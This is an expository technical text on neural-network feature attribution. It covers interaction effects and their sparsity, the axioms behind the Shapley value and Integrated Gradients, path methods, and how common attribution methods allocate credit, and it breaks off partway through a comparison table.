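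Softplus makes the expansion work but changes the split. The output still rises by 1, from 0.31 to 1.31, but each input now has an independent effect of 0.38, and the interaction effect is only 0.24. A sharper version, log(1 + e^(βz))/β with β = 10, is closer to ReLU and has an interaction effect of 0.86. However, in this example the Taylor series at the baseline fails to converge at the input whenever β is above about 1.8. For a ReLU network, it therefore seems safer to define the effects by the dividends and use the Taylor terms as a guide to how smooth functions behave.

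Deng and colleagues tested their formulas by rebuilding the scores of seven attribution methods from only the first- and second-order Taylor terms. On a three-layer network that recognised handwritten digits, the average error was at most 2.69%. The network used smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLU, and each baseline was the input with random noise added. These baselines were probably much closer to their inputs than a black image is to a photograph, so the result doesn't show that a few low-order terms are enough when a photograph is compared with a black image.

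### Do a few effects carry most of the output?

A whole image or a long text has too many sets of inputs for anyone to compute all the dividends. Most experiments therefore compute the effects among only about ten selected words or image regions, since ten inputs have 1,024 subsets.

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued since 2021 that these effects are sparse, meaning that only a few are large and the rest are close to zero. In a paper that year, Ren and colleagues tested text, image and tabular models and found that 10 to 100 effects were enough to approximate the outputs of most networks. One such effect comes from the phrase "take it easy", which has a meaning that its words do not have separately. Ren and colleagues also adjusted the baseline values within a small range around the average to make the effects sparser. This shortens the explanations, but it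 means that the values used to represent an absent input were chosen partly to produce sparsity.

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured sparsity in three language models, selecting ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. They counted the effects whose size exceeded 5% of the largest one. Out of 1,024 possible effects, OPT-1.3B had 29 such effects on average, Aquila-7B had 30 and LLaMA-7B had 51.

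They also proved an upper bound on the number of large effects under three conditions:

- Effects above some order are zero.
- The average output rises as more inputs are present.
- The average output does not fall too steeply under masking. With m′ inputs present, it must be at least (m′/m)ᵖ times the average with m present, for some constant p.

Under these conditions, the number of large effects of each order grows roughly like a power of d instead of exponentially, unless positive and negative effects almost cancel. In the language models, p was around 0.9 to 1.5 and the bound was 184 to 293 effects, well above the actual counts. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of sentences. The other sentences had more large effects, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than 1,024.

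The evidence now covers newer models. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) examines image classifiers, a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, and language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families. The average number of large effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model, and changed little with model size. The 100 largest effects alone reproduced the outputs on all masked copies with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) similarly reports about 50 effects per input.

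An R² of 0.997 is a very good fit, but using 100 effects to reproduce 1,024 outputs is only about a tenfold compression. For the image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer's features into 25 blocks and masked only the ten most active, so the measured effects describe how those ten regions combine while the rest of the image stays visible.

Similar effects also appear across different images and models. Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 most common large effects in photographs of people wearing glasses, and the list covered 83.0% of the large effects in an average photograph. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of open language models predicting the same next word. Effects that both models shared tended to involve few words and mostly raised the predicted word's score, while unshared effects were more complex and largely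 cancelled each other out. These findings make it less likely that the large effects are accidents of a single network, though all of them come from the same group's extraction method.

### When the effects are not sparse

In their 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues describe five cases where sparsity fails. One is random noise in the output. Computing the dividend of ten inputs means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so if each output has a small independent error, the error in the dividend is typically 32 times as large. Noise too small to matter for a prediction can therefore look like a complex joint effect.

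Another case is a large OR relationship, where any one of many inputs is enough. A network might recognise sky from any one of ten blue patches. If its output is 1 when at least one patch is present and 0 otherwise, all 1,023 dividends are 1 or −1, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

The group's later work deals with this by adding OR effects, which count as present when at least one input in a set is present. The procedure, described in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), divides each output into a part for ordinary dividends and a part for OR effects, and looks for the division that makes the effects sparsest. It also removes a small noise term.

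The 2026 counts come from fits of this kind, not from plain dividends. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) confirms that the fitted effects are sparser than the original dividends. Unlike the dividends, the fitted effects are not unique. With ten inputs there are about twice as many candidate effects as outputs, so many sets of effects can reproduce the same network, and the method selects a sparse one. Zhang and colleagues accept that these effects are not the only way to represent what a network does.

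Parity is a third exception. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of the ten inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Every dividend is then non-zero, and the largest has a magnitude of 512, although the output never exceeds 1.

*SPEX* (2025) uses a different set of building blocks, the terms of a Fourier transform. Each coefficient belongs to a set of inputs and is added or subtracted depending on whether an even or odd number of them is masked. The ten-input parity function needs only two of these coefficients, but a function that is 1 only when all ten inputs are present needs all 1,024, even though it has a single dividend. Sparsity therefore depends on the building blocks as well as on the network.

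Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, tested whether the Fourier form is sparse for much longer inputs. They ran models on randomly masked inputs, fitted decision trees to the outputs and read the Fourier coefficients off the trees. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words and captioned images of 60 to 85 parts, about 200 coefficients fitted the outputs as well as the full set from the trees. The large coefficients were also hierarchical. When a set of inputs had a large coefficient, more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one of those inputs had one too.

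These findings give some independent support to the Shanghai group's claim. A Fourier coefficient for k inputs translates into at most 2ᵏ dividends, so if most of the large coefficients involve only two or three inputs, the dividends must be fairly sparse too. However, Butler and colleagues measured the fit over all possible masks, and nearly all masks of a long review remove about half of its words. A good fit on such texts doesn't guarantee a good fit when only one or two words are missing.

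## Which rules of fair division have been proposed, and what does each single out?

In the study-room classifier, the book, the desk and the lamp together produce an interaction effect of 2, but the network's outputs don't determine each object's share. Economists face the same problem when several parties share a profit or a bill. They usually write down conditions that a fair division should meet, called axioms, and prove which rules meet them. Two rules from this tradition dominate feature attribution. The Shapley value suits inputs that are either present or absent, and Integrated Gradients (IG) suits inputs that can change gradually.

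### Shapley's four axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a game among its players. In attribution, the players are the d inputs and the payoff is the value function v. Sarpong and Commey list four axioms:

- **Completeness.** The scores sum to the output with all inputs present minus the output with none present.
- **Symmetry.** If two inputs always change v by the same amount when added to the same set, they get the same score.
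- **Null input.** If adding an input never changes v, its score is zero.
- **Linearity.** If v = a·v₁ + b·v₂, then each score for v is a times the score for v₁ plus b times the score for v₂.

Exactly one rule meets all four:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when the inputs arrive in a random order. With three inputs, this probability is ⅓ when S is empty, ⅙ for each of the two sets with one input, and ⅓ when S contains both other inputs. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of input i to the set S.

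The proof that no other rule works breaks the game into simple pieces. For any non-empty set of inputs T, let u_T be the game that pays 1 when every input in T is present and 0 otherwise. The lamp with two switches is a game of this kind. Three of the axioms settle it:

1. An input outside T never changes the payoff, so the null-input axiom gives it 0.
2. The inputs in T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores.
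3. By completeness the scores sum to 1, so each input in T gets 1/|T|.

Apart from the constant v(∅), every value function is a weighted sum of such games, and the weight of u_T is the dividend H(T). Linearity then fixes all the scores:

φᵢ = Σ H(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

The Shapley value therefore divides every joint effect equally among the inputs that produce it. In the study room, the book gets 3 + ⅔ and the desk and the lamp get ⅔ each. Averaging over the orders of arrival gives the same result. The desk adds 2 when it arrives last, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise.

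### What the axioms mean for a network

Completeness matters most when the output is a quantity. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. An exact sum matters less for a classifier that only has to pick the right label.

The null-input axiom is hard to object to if adding an input changes v only when the network responds to that input. This condition can fail when v is defined as a conditional expectation.

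The proof applies symmetry to each joint effect separately, and within a joint effect the inputs are always interchangeable. Symmetry and linearity together therefore force an equal split of every joint effect in every network, even though two inputs of a trained network are almost never exactly interchangeable.

Linearity is the hardest axiom to justify, though there are some arguments for it. A logit is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, plus a constant, so linearity lets us score each neuron separately and add up the results. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of ensembles. When several models take a weighted vote, it seems natural to combine their attribution scores with the same weights. But networks apply non-linear functions at nearly every layer, and the pieces that the proof adds up need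 not correspond to anything inside the network. If f is the larger of two inputs that both equal 1, the pieces are 1, 1 and −1, and the network may never compute the −1.

Other rules become possible without linearity. One divides each joint effect in proportion to the sizes of the inputs' independent effects, or equally if those are all zero, and meets the other three axioms. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley scores are 4 and 2, while the proportional rule gives 4.5 and 1.5. This has some appeal, because the input that does more alone also gets more of the joint effect. But if we change the coefficient of x₁ from 3 to 1, the proportional score of x₂ rises from 1.5 to 2, even though x₂ still adds 1 without x₁ and 3 with it.

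An axiom called consistency excludes this behaviour. It requires that an input's score not fall when a change to the model makes the input's marginal contribution at least as large for every set. For a network, this seems easier to defend than linearity. Sarpong and Commey report a theorem from the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets consistency, completeness and the condition that an input equal to its baseline scores zero. These three conditions do not quite single out the Shapley value, because a rule that always switches on x₁ before x₂ also meets them, yet gives the lamp's whole output to the second switch. Adding symmetry excludes that rule and leaves only the Shapley value.

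### Two axioms for gradients

The Shapley value uses only outputs for which each input is fully present or fully absent. A pixel or a blood-pressure reading can also take values in between, and the gradient describes how the output changes across those values. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method based on gradients and began with two axioms.

Their sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one part and produce different outputs, that part gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this test because of saturation. Their example is a single ReLU neuron that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals the earlier function min(x, 1). Guided backpropagation, an older propagation rule, fails for a similar reason, since it passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is active at the input.

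The other axiom is implementation invariance. Two networks that produce the same output for every possible input must get the same scores, even if their internal calculations differ. LRP breaks this axiom, and so does DeepLIFT, a propagation rule that replaces each neuron's gradient with its average slope between the baseline and the input. To see how, take two networks with non-negative inputs:

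f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

The networks f and g compute the same function. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In f, the input to the only ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. Its average slope is therefore ½, so DeepLIFT gives the two inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner ReLU has an average slope of ⅔ and the outer one has a slope of 1, so the scores are 2 and −1.

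Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can arrive at either set of weights by chance, and that which set it reaches should not affect the explanation. This argument is persuasive if a faithful explanation describes the model's behaviour. But someone might instead want to know the steps by which a network reached its answer, and might reasonably expect different explanations for f and g. This is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness.

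### Integrated Gradients and other path methods

IG meets both axioms. It belongs to a family called path methods, which follow a path γ(t) from the baseline x′ at t = 0 to the input x at t = 1. At each point, the method multiplies the slope of f in the direction of input i by the speed at which input i is changing, and it adds up the results:

scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt.

IG uses the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Each input then changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the general formula reduces to the IG formula given earlier.

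IG applies the Aumann-Shapley value to neural networks. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. Economists used this extension to divide the cost of a project among its users, and IG is the same rule with the network's output in place of the cost.

We can see where the straight line comes from by cutting each input's change into a thousand equal steps and treating every step as a player. If the steps arrive in random order, the inputs nearly always progress at about the same rate, so when half of all the steps have arrived, each input is about halfway from its baseline to its final value. The inputs therefore stay close to the straight line, and the Shapley values of each input's steps add up to approximately its IG score.

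For a smooth function, the chain rule guarantees that the scores of any path method sum to f(x) − f(x′). Networks with ReLU units are not differentiable everywhere, so they need a separate argument. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that the original proof of this property, called completeness, assumed too little, because a path can run entirely through points where the derivative does not exist. They proved completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded, as long as the derivative exists at almost every point of the path.

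The function max(x₁, x₂) fails this condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the inputs are always tied, so even IG can depend on the implementation there. If a program computes the function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and treats the slope of ReLU at zero as 0, as most software does, IG gives all the credit to x₂. If the program instead computes x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), IG gives all the credit to x₁.

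### How the path decides who gets the credit

Lerma and Lucas use the product f = x₁x₂ to show how much the scores depend on the path. The slope of f in the direction of x₁ is x₂. For a path that rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x₁ is therefore the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | ½ | ½ |
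| Curve x₂ = x₁² | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Curve x₂ = x₁⁹ | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| Along the bottom edge, then up | 0 | 1 |
| Up the left edge, then across | 1 | 0 |
| Once clockwise around the square, then the straight line | 1½ | −½ |

Every row sums to 1, so completeness alone rules out none of these answers. Lundstrom and colleagues note that each additional loop in the last row adds 1 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂.

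The two paths along the edges correspond to switching the inputs on one at a time, and averaging their attributions gives the Shapley value. With d inputs and a fixed baseline, the average is over d! such paths. The Shapley value agrees with IG for this product, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the smaller of x₁ and x₂, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). IG gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because the output is 0 unless both are switched on. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

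A practical reason to prefer integrated gradients (IG) is that it needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so adding them one at a time in even a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the network.

### The claim that IG is unique

Sundararajan and colleagues also wanted to show that the straight line is the right path in principle. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the null-input axiom and implementation invariance, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry, but both claims are false as stated.

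The claim about path methods relies on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about sharing costs. In Friedman's setting, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Every rule that meets completeness, linearity and the null-input axiom is then an average of monotone path methods, in which no input reverses direction. But a network's output can fall as an input grows, so an attribution method has to allow negative scores. Once negative shares are allowed, methods whose paths let an input reverse direction also meet the axioms.

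Lundstrom and colleagues demonstrate this with f = x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). Their path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). f stays at 0 on the way up, rises by 1 as x₁ increases, and falls by 1 as x₂ decreases. The scores are therefore 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, which correctly sum to 0, and the method meets all four axioms. But f never falls when either input increases, so no average of monotone paths could produce the −1. The same gap undermined arguments in two later papers, including Sundararajan and Najmi's argument that IG is unique. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether a method that is not an average of path methods, monotone or not, could also meet the four axioms.

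The claim about symmetry fails for a different reason. The axiom applies only when two inputs play the same role in f and also share the same value and the same baseline, so it says nothing about the path in other cases. Lerma and Lucas gave the first counterexample. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave another, in which every input follows

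γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

Inputs with the same value and baseline move together, so the method preserves symmetry. Inputs that travel different distances move at different rates, which bends the path. For example, the product x₁x₂ rises from 0 to ½ between (0, 0) and (1, ½). IG gives each input ¼, while the curved path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom that covers inputs with different values, but found that a path other than the straight line satisfies it as well.

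These counterexamples are not a reason to stop using IG. Lerma and Lucas called their own path artificial and saw no reason to replace the straight line with it. But the mistaken claim still appears in Sarpong and Commey's survey, which describes IG as singled out by sensitivity, implementation invariance, completeness, linearity, the null-input axiom and symmetry, "within the attribution classes considered in the cited papers". The curved path is in the class of path methods and meets all six conditions.

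### Axioms that do single out IG

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim about path methods by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if f never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the null-input axiom are averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds to f a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear function's scores. Both IG and the fixed-baseline Shapley value satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms do not distinguish between them.

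In the journal version of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) prove that each of the following sets of conditions leaves only IG.

| Methods considered | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry, scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, scale invariance, proportionality |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, null input, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
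| All baseline methods, for functions with a Taylor series | A rule for products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations |

**Scale invariance** means that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the scores. It closes the gap in the symmetry argument. We can rescale each input that changes to go from 0 to 1. These inputs then share the same value and baseline, so symmetry forces them to move together along the diagonal, and undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into a straight line. The curved path violates this rule. If we measure x₂ in units half as large, so that it goes from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to ½, the scores change from 0.4 and 0.1 to ¼ and ¼.

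This is probably the easiest of the added axioms to accept. But the result also assumes that the method uses a single path, and the main argument for that is that it requires less computation. The Shapley value satisfies both symmetry and scale invariance by averaging over many paths.

**Proportionality** requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the baseline is zero and f depends only on the sum of the inputs. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), IG divides the output of 64 into 16 and 48, in the required ratio of 1 to 3, whereas the Shapley scores are 19 and 45. The axiom makes sense for investors who put dollars into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for machine learning.

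**Symmetric monotonicity** requires that if the slope of f in one input is nowhere greater than the slope of g in another, the first input's score per unit of change is not greater either. Let f = x₁x₂² and g = x₂³/3, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of zero. The slope of f in x₁ and the slope of g in x₂ are both x₂², so the two scores must be equal. IG gives ⅓ to each, but the Shapley value violates the rule by giving ½ to x₁ in f and ⅓ to x₂ in g. Comparing scores per unit is reasonable for two pixels, but it means little for age in years and income in dollars.

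**The rule for products of powers** divides the credit for each product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They find the equal split naive because x₁ enters the multiplication a hundred times. But removing either input reduces the output to zero, which is a good reason to treat them equally.

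Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists, because economists have proved that no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property. They suggest using the more distinctive axioms to identify when integrated gradients (IG) is preferable.

### Choosing a path

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of path from the division of credit along it. They prove that once the path is fixed, the path formula is the only rule that meets a set of axioms. These include completeness, linearity, a null-input axiom and two conditions specific to paths: the speed of travel along the path must not affect the scores, and an input's score may depend only on the rate at which that input changes the output at each point.

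The argument resembles Shapley's proof. It uses a second function in which input i changes the output at the same rate as in f, while the other inputs do not change it. The null-input axiom gives the others zero, so by completeness input i gets the whole change in output, which is the integral of its rate. Its rate in f is the same, so its score in f is too. The proof relies mainly on the condition on rates, which excludes in advance any rule that lets an input's score depend on what the other inputs contribute. It also requires the second function to exist, which it may not if the path crosses itself.

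Zhang and colleagues choose the path using optimal transport, which moves a reference distribution, such as random noise, onto the distribution of real data with as little total movement as possible. In the ideal case, each point travels in a straight line, and the method reduces to IG with a baseline matched to the individual input. In practice, a generative model learns an approximation. The path does not depend on the network being explained, so the scores stay linear. Methods that choose a path from the network's own gradients can lose linearity, because adding two networks together may change the path.

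## How do fourteen common methods divide the credit, and is the division faithful?

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients (IG) come from theories of fair division, but most attribution methods started from a practical idea, such as covering part of a photograph or passing credit back through the layers. These ideas are hard to compare directly. In 2023, Deng and colleagues put fourteen popular methods on the same footing by proving that each of them computes scores of the form

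aᵢ = Σ w(i, j) · H({j}) + Σ w(i, S) · H(S).

The first sum runs over all inputs j, and H({j}) is the independent effect of input j. The second runs over all sets S of two or more inputs, and H(S) is the interaction effect of S. The factors w are the method's allocation weights. The effects depend only on the network, the input being explained and the baseline, so if two of these methods use the same baseline, any difference between their attributions comes from the weights.

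### Covering an input or a patch

When single-input occlusion masks input i, every effect that involves i disappears and all the others remain. The method therefore assigns a weight of 1 to i's independent effect and to every interaction effect that involves i.

For example, the study-room classifier f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book outputs 5 when all three objects are present. Removing the book lowers the output to 0, and removing either the desk or the lamp lowers it to 3, so the occlusion scores are 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp. The scores sum to 9 instead of 5 because occlusion counts the interaction effect of 2 three times, once for each object.

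Patch occlusion covers a square patch of pixels at once and gives every pixel in it the full drop in the output. If the book and the desk are in the same patch, covering it lowers the output from 5 to 0, so both score 5. The desk's score therefore includes the 3 that the book contributes on its own.

Prediction Difference replaces an input with many sampled values instead of one, such as values that are plausible given the other inputs, and averages the resulting drops in the output. For each sampled value, the weights are the same as in single-input occlusion.

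### Equal shares and shares by degree

The Shapley value, as its axioms require, divides the interaction effect of a set S equally among its members, so each receives 1/|S| of it. Adding the inputs in random order and averaging gives the same share, because the effect enters the output when the last member of S is added, and each member is equally likely to be last. An input's independent effect is credited entirely to that input.

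For IG, take a single term I(κ) of the Taylor expansion at the baseline. The input xᵢ has degree κᵢ in this term, and K is the sum of all the degrees. At a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input, each input has covered a fraction t of its distance, so the term has reached tᴷ · I(κ). IG multiplies the slope of the term in the direction of xᵢ by the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives κᵢ · tᴷ⁻¹ · I(κ). Adding this up along the line gives

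∫₀¹ κᵢ · tᴷ⁻¹ · I(κ) dt = (κᵢ/K) · I(κ).

Each input's share of a term is therefore its degree divided by the term's total degree, so a term with only one input goes entirely to that input.

The table shows the scores these rules give for the study room and for the product x₁²x₂x₃², which Deng and colleagues use to compare IG with the Shapley value. All inputs are 1 and all baselines are 0. The table includes Gradient×Input because its scores are closely related to those of IG.

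| Rule | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient×Input | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |
| IG | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 | ⅖ | ⅕ | ⅖ | 1 |

The Shapley value and IG divide the credit the same way in the study room example because the book, the desk and the lamp each have degree 1 in the joint term. They divide it differently for x₁²x₂x₃², where the degrees are 2, 1 and 2.

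IG and the Shapley value can divide credit very differently. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, used the function x₁x₂² + x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂x₃² at (10, 2, 1), where the output is 2,240. IG assigns 1,593.3 to x₁ and 566.7 to x₂, while the Shapley value assigns 1,086.7 to each of them. They recommend IG when the inputs are amounts that partners have invested, because a larger investment deserves a larger return. For neighbouring pixels they prefer the Shapley value, because a brighter pixel is not necessarily more important.

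This advice is only partly right, because IG weights the inputs to a product by their exponents, not their values. In the first product, x₁x₂², x₂ is 2 and gets two-thirds of the credit, while x₁ is 10 and gets one-third. IG does favour the larger input when the output depends on the sum of the inputs. In the earlier example of (x₁ + x₂)³, the terms in which the larger input has the higher exponent are also the larger terms.

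IG's weights also apply to individual Taylor terms, which matters when several terms make up one interaction effect. Let f = x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 0 whichever inputs are present, so every independent and interaction effect is zero. Yet IG gives ⅓ to x₁ and −⅓ to x₂, because it divides the two terms differently. Multiplying a zero effect by a weight cannot produce these scores, so the general formula is exact for IG only if we treat each Taylor term as a separate effect. The Shapley value and occlusion avoid this problem because they use only the outputs of masked inputs.

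### Gradient×Input, read from both ends

According to Deng and colleagues, Gradient×Input keeps only the first-order term of each input's independent effect. For the study room, the only first-order term in the Taylor expansion at the baseline is 3·book, so the scores should be 3, 0 and 0, but they are actually 5, 2 and 2.

The mismatch arises because the proof expands the function at the input, while the effects in the general formula come from an expansion at the baseline. An expansion at the full study room describes the loss of output as objects disappear. Its first-order terms are losses of 5, 2 and 2. Each of the three pairs of objects adds a correction of −2, and all three objects together add a correction of 2, so the total loss is 9 − 6 + 2 = 5. Gradient×Input keeps the first-order terms and leaves out the corrections, which sum to −4, so it is a first-order approximation at the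 input.

The same scores look different when the Taylor expansion is taken at the baseline. If the baseline is zero, multiplying the derivative of a Taylor term with respect to xᵢ by xᵢ gives κᵢ times that term, so Gradient×Input credits xᵢ with κᵢ times each term, provided that the series converges around the input. IG uses the same weights divided by K. In this expansion, Gradient×Input leaves nothing out, but it counts each term K times. For f = x₁² at x₁ = 1, it gives a score of 2, although the output is 1.

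Occlusion scores can also be described correctly in two ways, depending on where the function is expanded. In 2021, Deng and colleagues expanded it at the input and concluded that occlusion captures independent effects and misses interactions. The 2023 paper expands it at the baseline and concludes that occlusion counts every interaction in full for each input involved.

The Shapley value and IG do not have this ambiguity. Shapley scores stay the same when all the orders of arrival are reversed, as do IG scores when the direction of the straight line is reversed. In the expansion at the full study room, the Shapley value gives the book its loss of 5, half of each of the two corrections of −2, and a third of the final correction of 2. The result is 5 − 1 − 1 + ⅔ = 3⅔, as before.

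### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies a similar idea to a network's internal features. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the photograph certain features appear. Grad-CAM proceeds in four steps:

1. For each map, average the gradient of the class output over all positions. This gives one weight per map.
2. At each position, multiply the value in each map by that map's weight and add up the results.
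3. Replace negative totals with zero.
4. Enlarge the coarse grid to the size of the photograph.

Deng and colleagues show that the first two steps amount to Gradient×Input on a network simplified to a linear function of each map's average value. They count the missing higher-order terms as a fault. In 2021, Deng and colleagues had argued instead that the part of the network after the feature maps is simple enough for a first-order approximation.

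Either verdict can be right, depending on the network. Many image classifiers average each feature map and then apply a single linear layer, which makes the approximation exact. The totals from the second step then sum to the class output minus a constant. If several non-linear layers follow the feature maps, the approximation can be poor. In both cases, Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network after the feature maps, not how the pixels produced them.

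### Six rules for passing credit back

The remaining methods start at the output and pass credit back one layer at a time. Consider a neuron that receives contributions zᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ from the neurons below it, adds a bias s, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. If the neuron holds an amount of credit a, each method has a rule for dividing a among the neurons below:

- **LRP-ε** gives neuron i the fraction zᵢ/(Σz + s) of a. A very small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero.
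- **LRP-αβ** separates the positive contributions from the negative ones. The positive group gets α · a and the negative group gets −β · a, where α − β = 1. Within each group, the rule divides the amount in proportion to the contributions.
- **Deep Taylor** is the special case with α = 1 and β = 0, so all the credit goes to the positive group.
- **DeepLIFT Rescale** uses changes from the baseline, Δzᵢ, instead of the contributions themselves. Neuron i gets the fraction Δzᵢ/ΣΔz.
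- **DeepLIFT RevealCancel** treats the positive changes as one player and the negative changes as another, and gives each player its Shapley value. It then divides each amount within the group in proportion to the changes.
- **Deep SHAP** treats every neuron below as a player and gives each one its Shapley value for the neuron above.

We can see how these rules differ with a ReLU neuron that has no bias and receives contributions of 3, 1 and −1. All baselines are zero and the neuron outputs 3, so the credit to divide is 3.

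| Rule | Contribution 3 | Contribution 1 | Contribution −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Deep SHAP | 2.83 | 0.83 | −0.67 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 2.63 | 0.88 | −0.5 |
| Deep Taylor | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 |

Every row sums to 3, up to rounding. LRP-ε and DeepLIFT Rescale agree because there is no bias and the baseline is zero. Deep SHAP and RevealCancel give the negative contribution a score closer to zero because the ReLU limits how much it can lower the output. When the negative contribution acts alone, the output stays at 0.

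In a network of ReLU neurons, LRP-ε gives the same scores as Gradient×Input, apart from the effect of ε. An active ReLU neuron outputs exactly the sum it receives, so LRP-ε passes Wᵢⱼxᵢ · aⱼ/xⱼ from neuron j to neuron i. If we divide by xᵢ and add up over the active neurons above, we get

aᵢ/xᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼ · aⱼ/xⱼ.

Gradients pass back through active ReLU neurons by the same equation, and both calculations start from 1 at the output. At the input layer, aᵢ/xᵢ therefore equals the gradient, so aᵢ equals the gradient times the input.

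For a single neuron, DeepLIFT Rescale gives the same scores as IG. At each point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the derivative of the neuron's output with respect to xᵢ is Wᵢ times the slope of the activation function, and that slope is the same for every i. The IG scores are therefore proportional to Δzᵢ, which is Wᵢ times the change in xᵢ.

### Three principles and fourteen verdicts

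Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging whether a method's weights are faithful:

- **Low approximation error.** The method should account for nearly all of the network's independent and interaction effects.
- **Nothing to uninvolved inputs.** An independent effect should go only to its own input, and an interaction effect only to the inputs in its set.
- **Complete allocation.** The amounts that all inputs receive from an effect should sum to exactly that effect.

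The next table gives each method's allocation weights and the verdict on whether its division is faithful. An asterisk marks results that hold for a single layer, where the "inputs" are the neurons of the layer below. K⁺ is the total degree, within a term, of the neurons that push the neuron above in the same direction as i does.

| Method | Weight on i's independent effect | Weight on a joint effect that involves i | Weight on effects that do not involve i | Principle violated |
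|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | Complete allocation |
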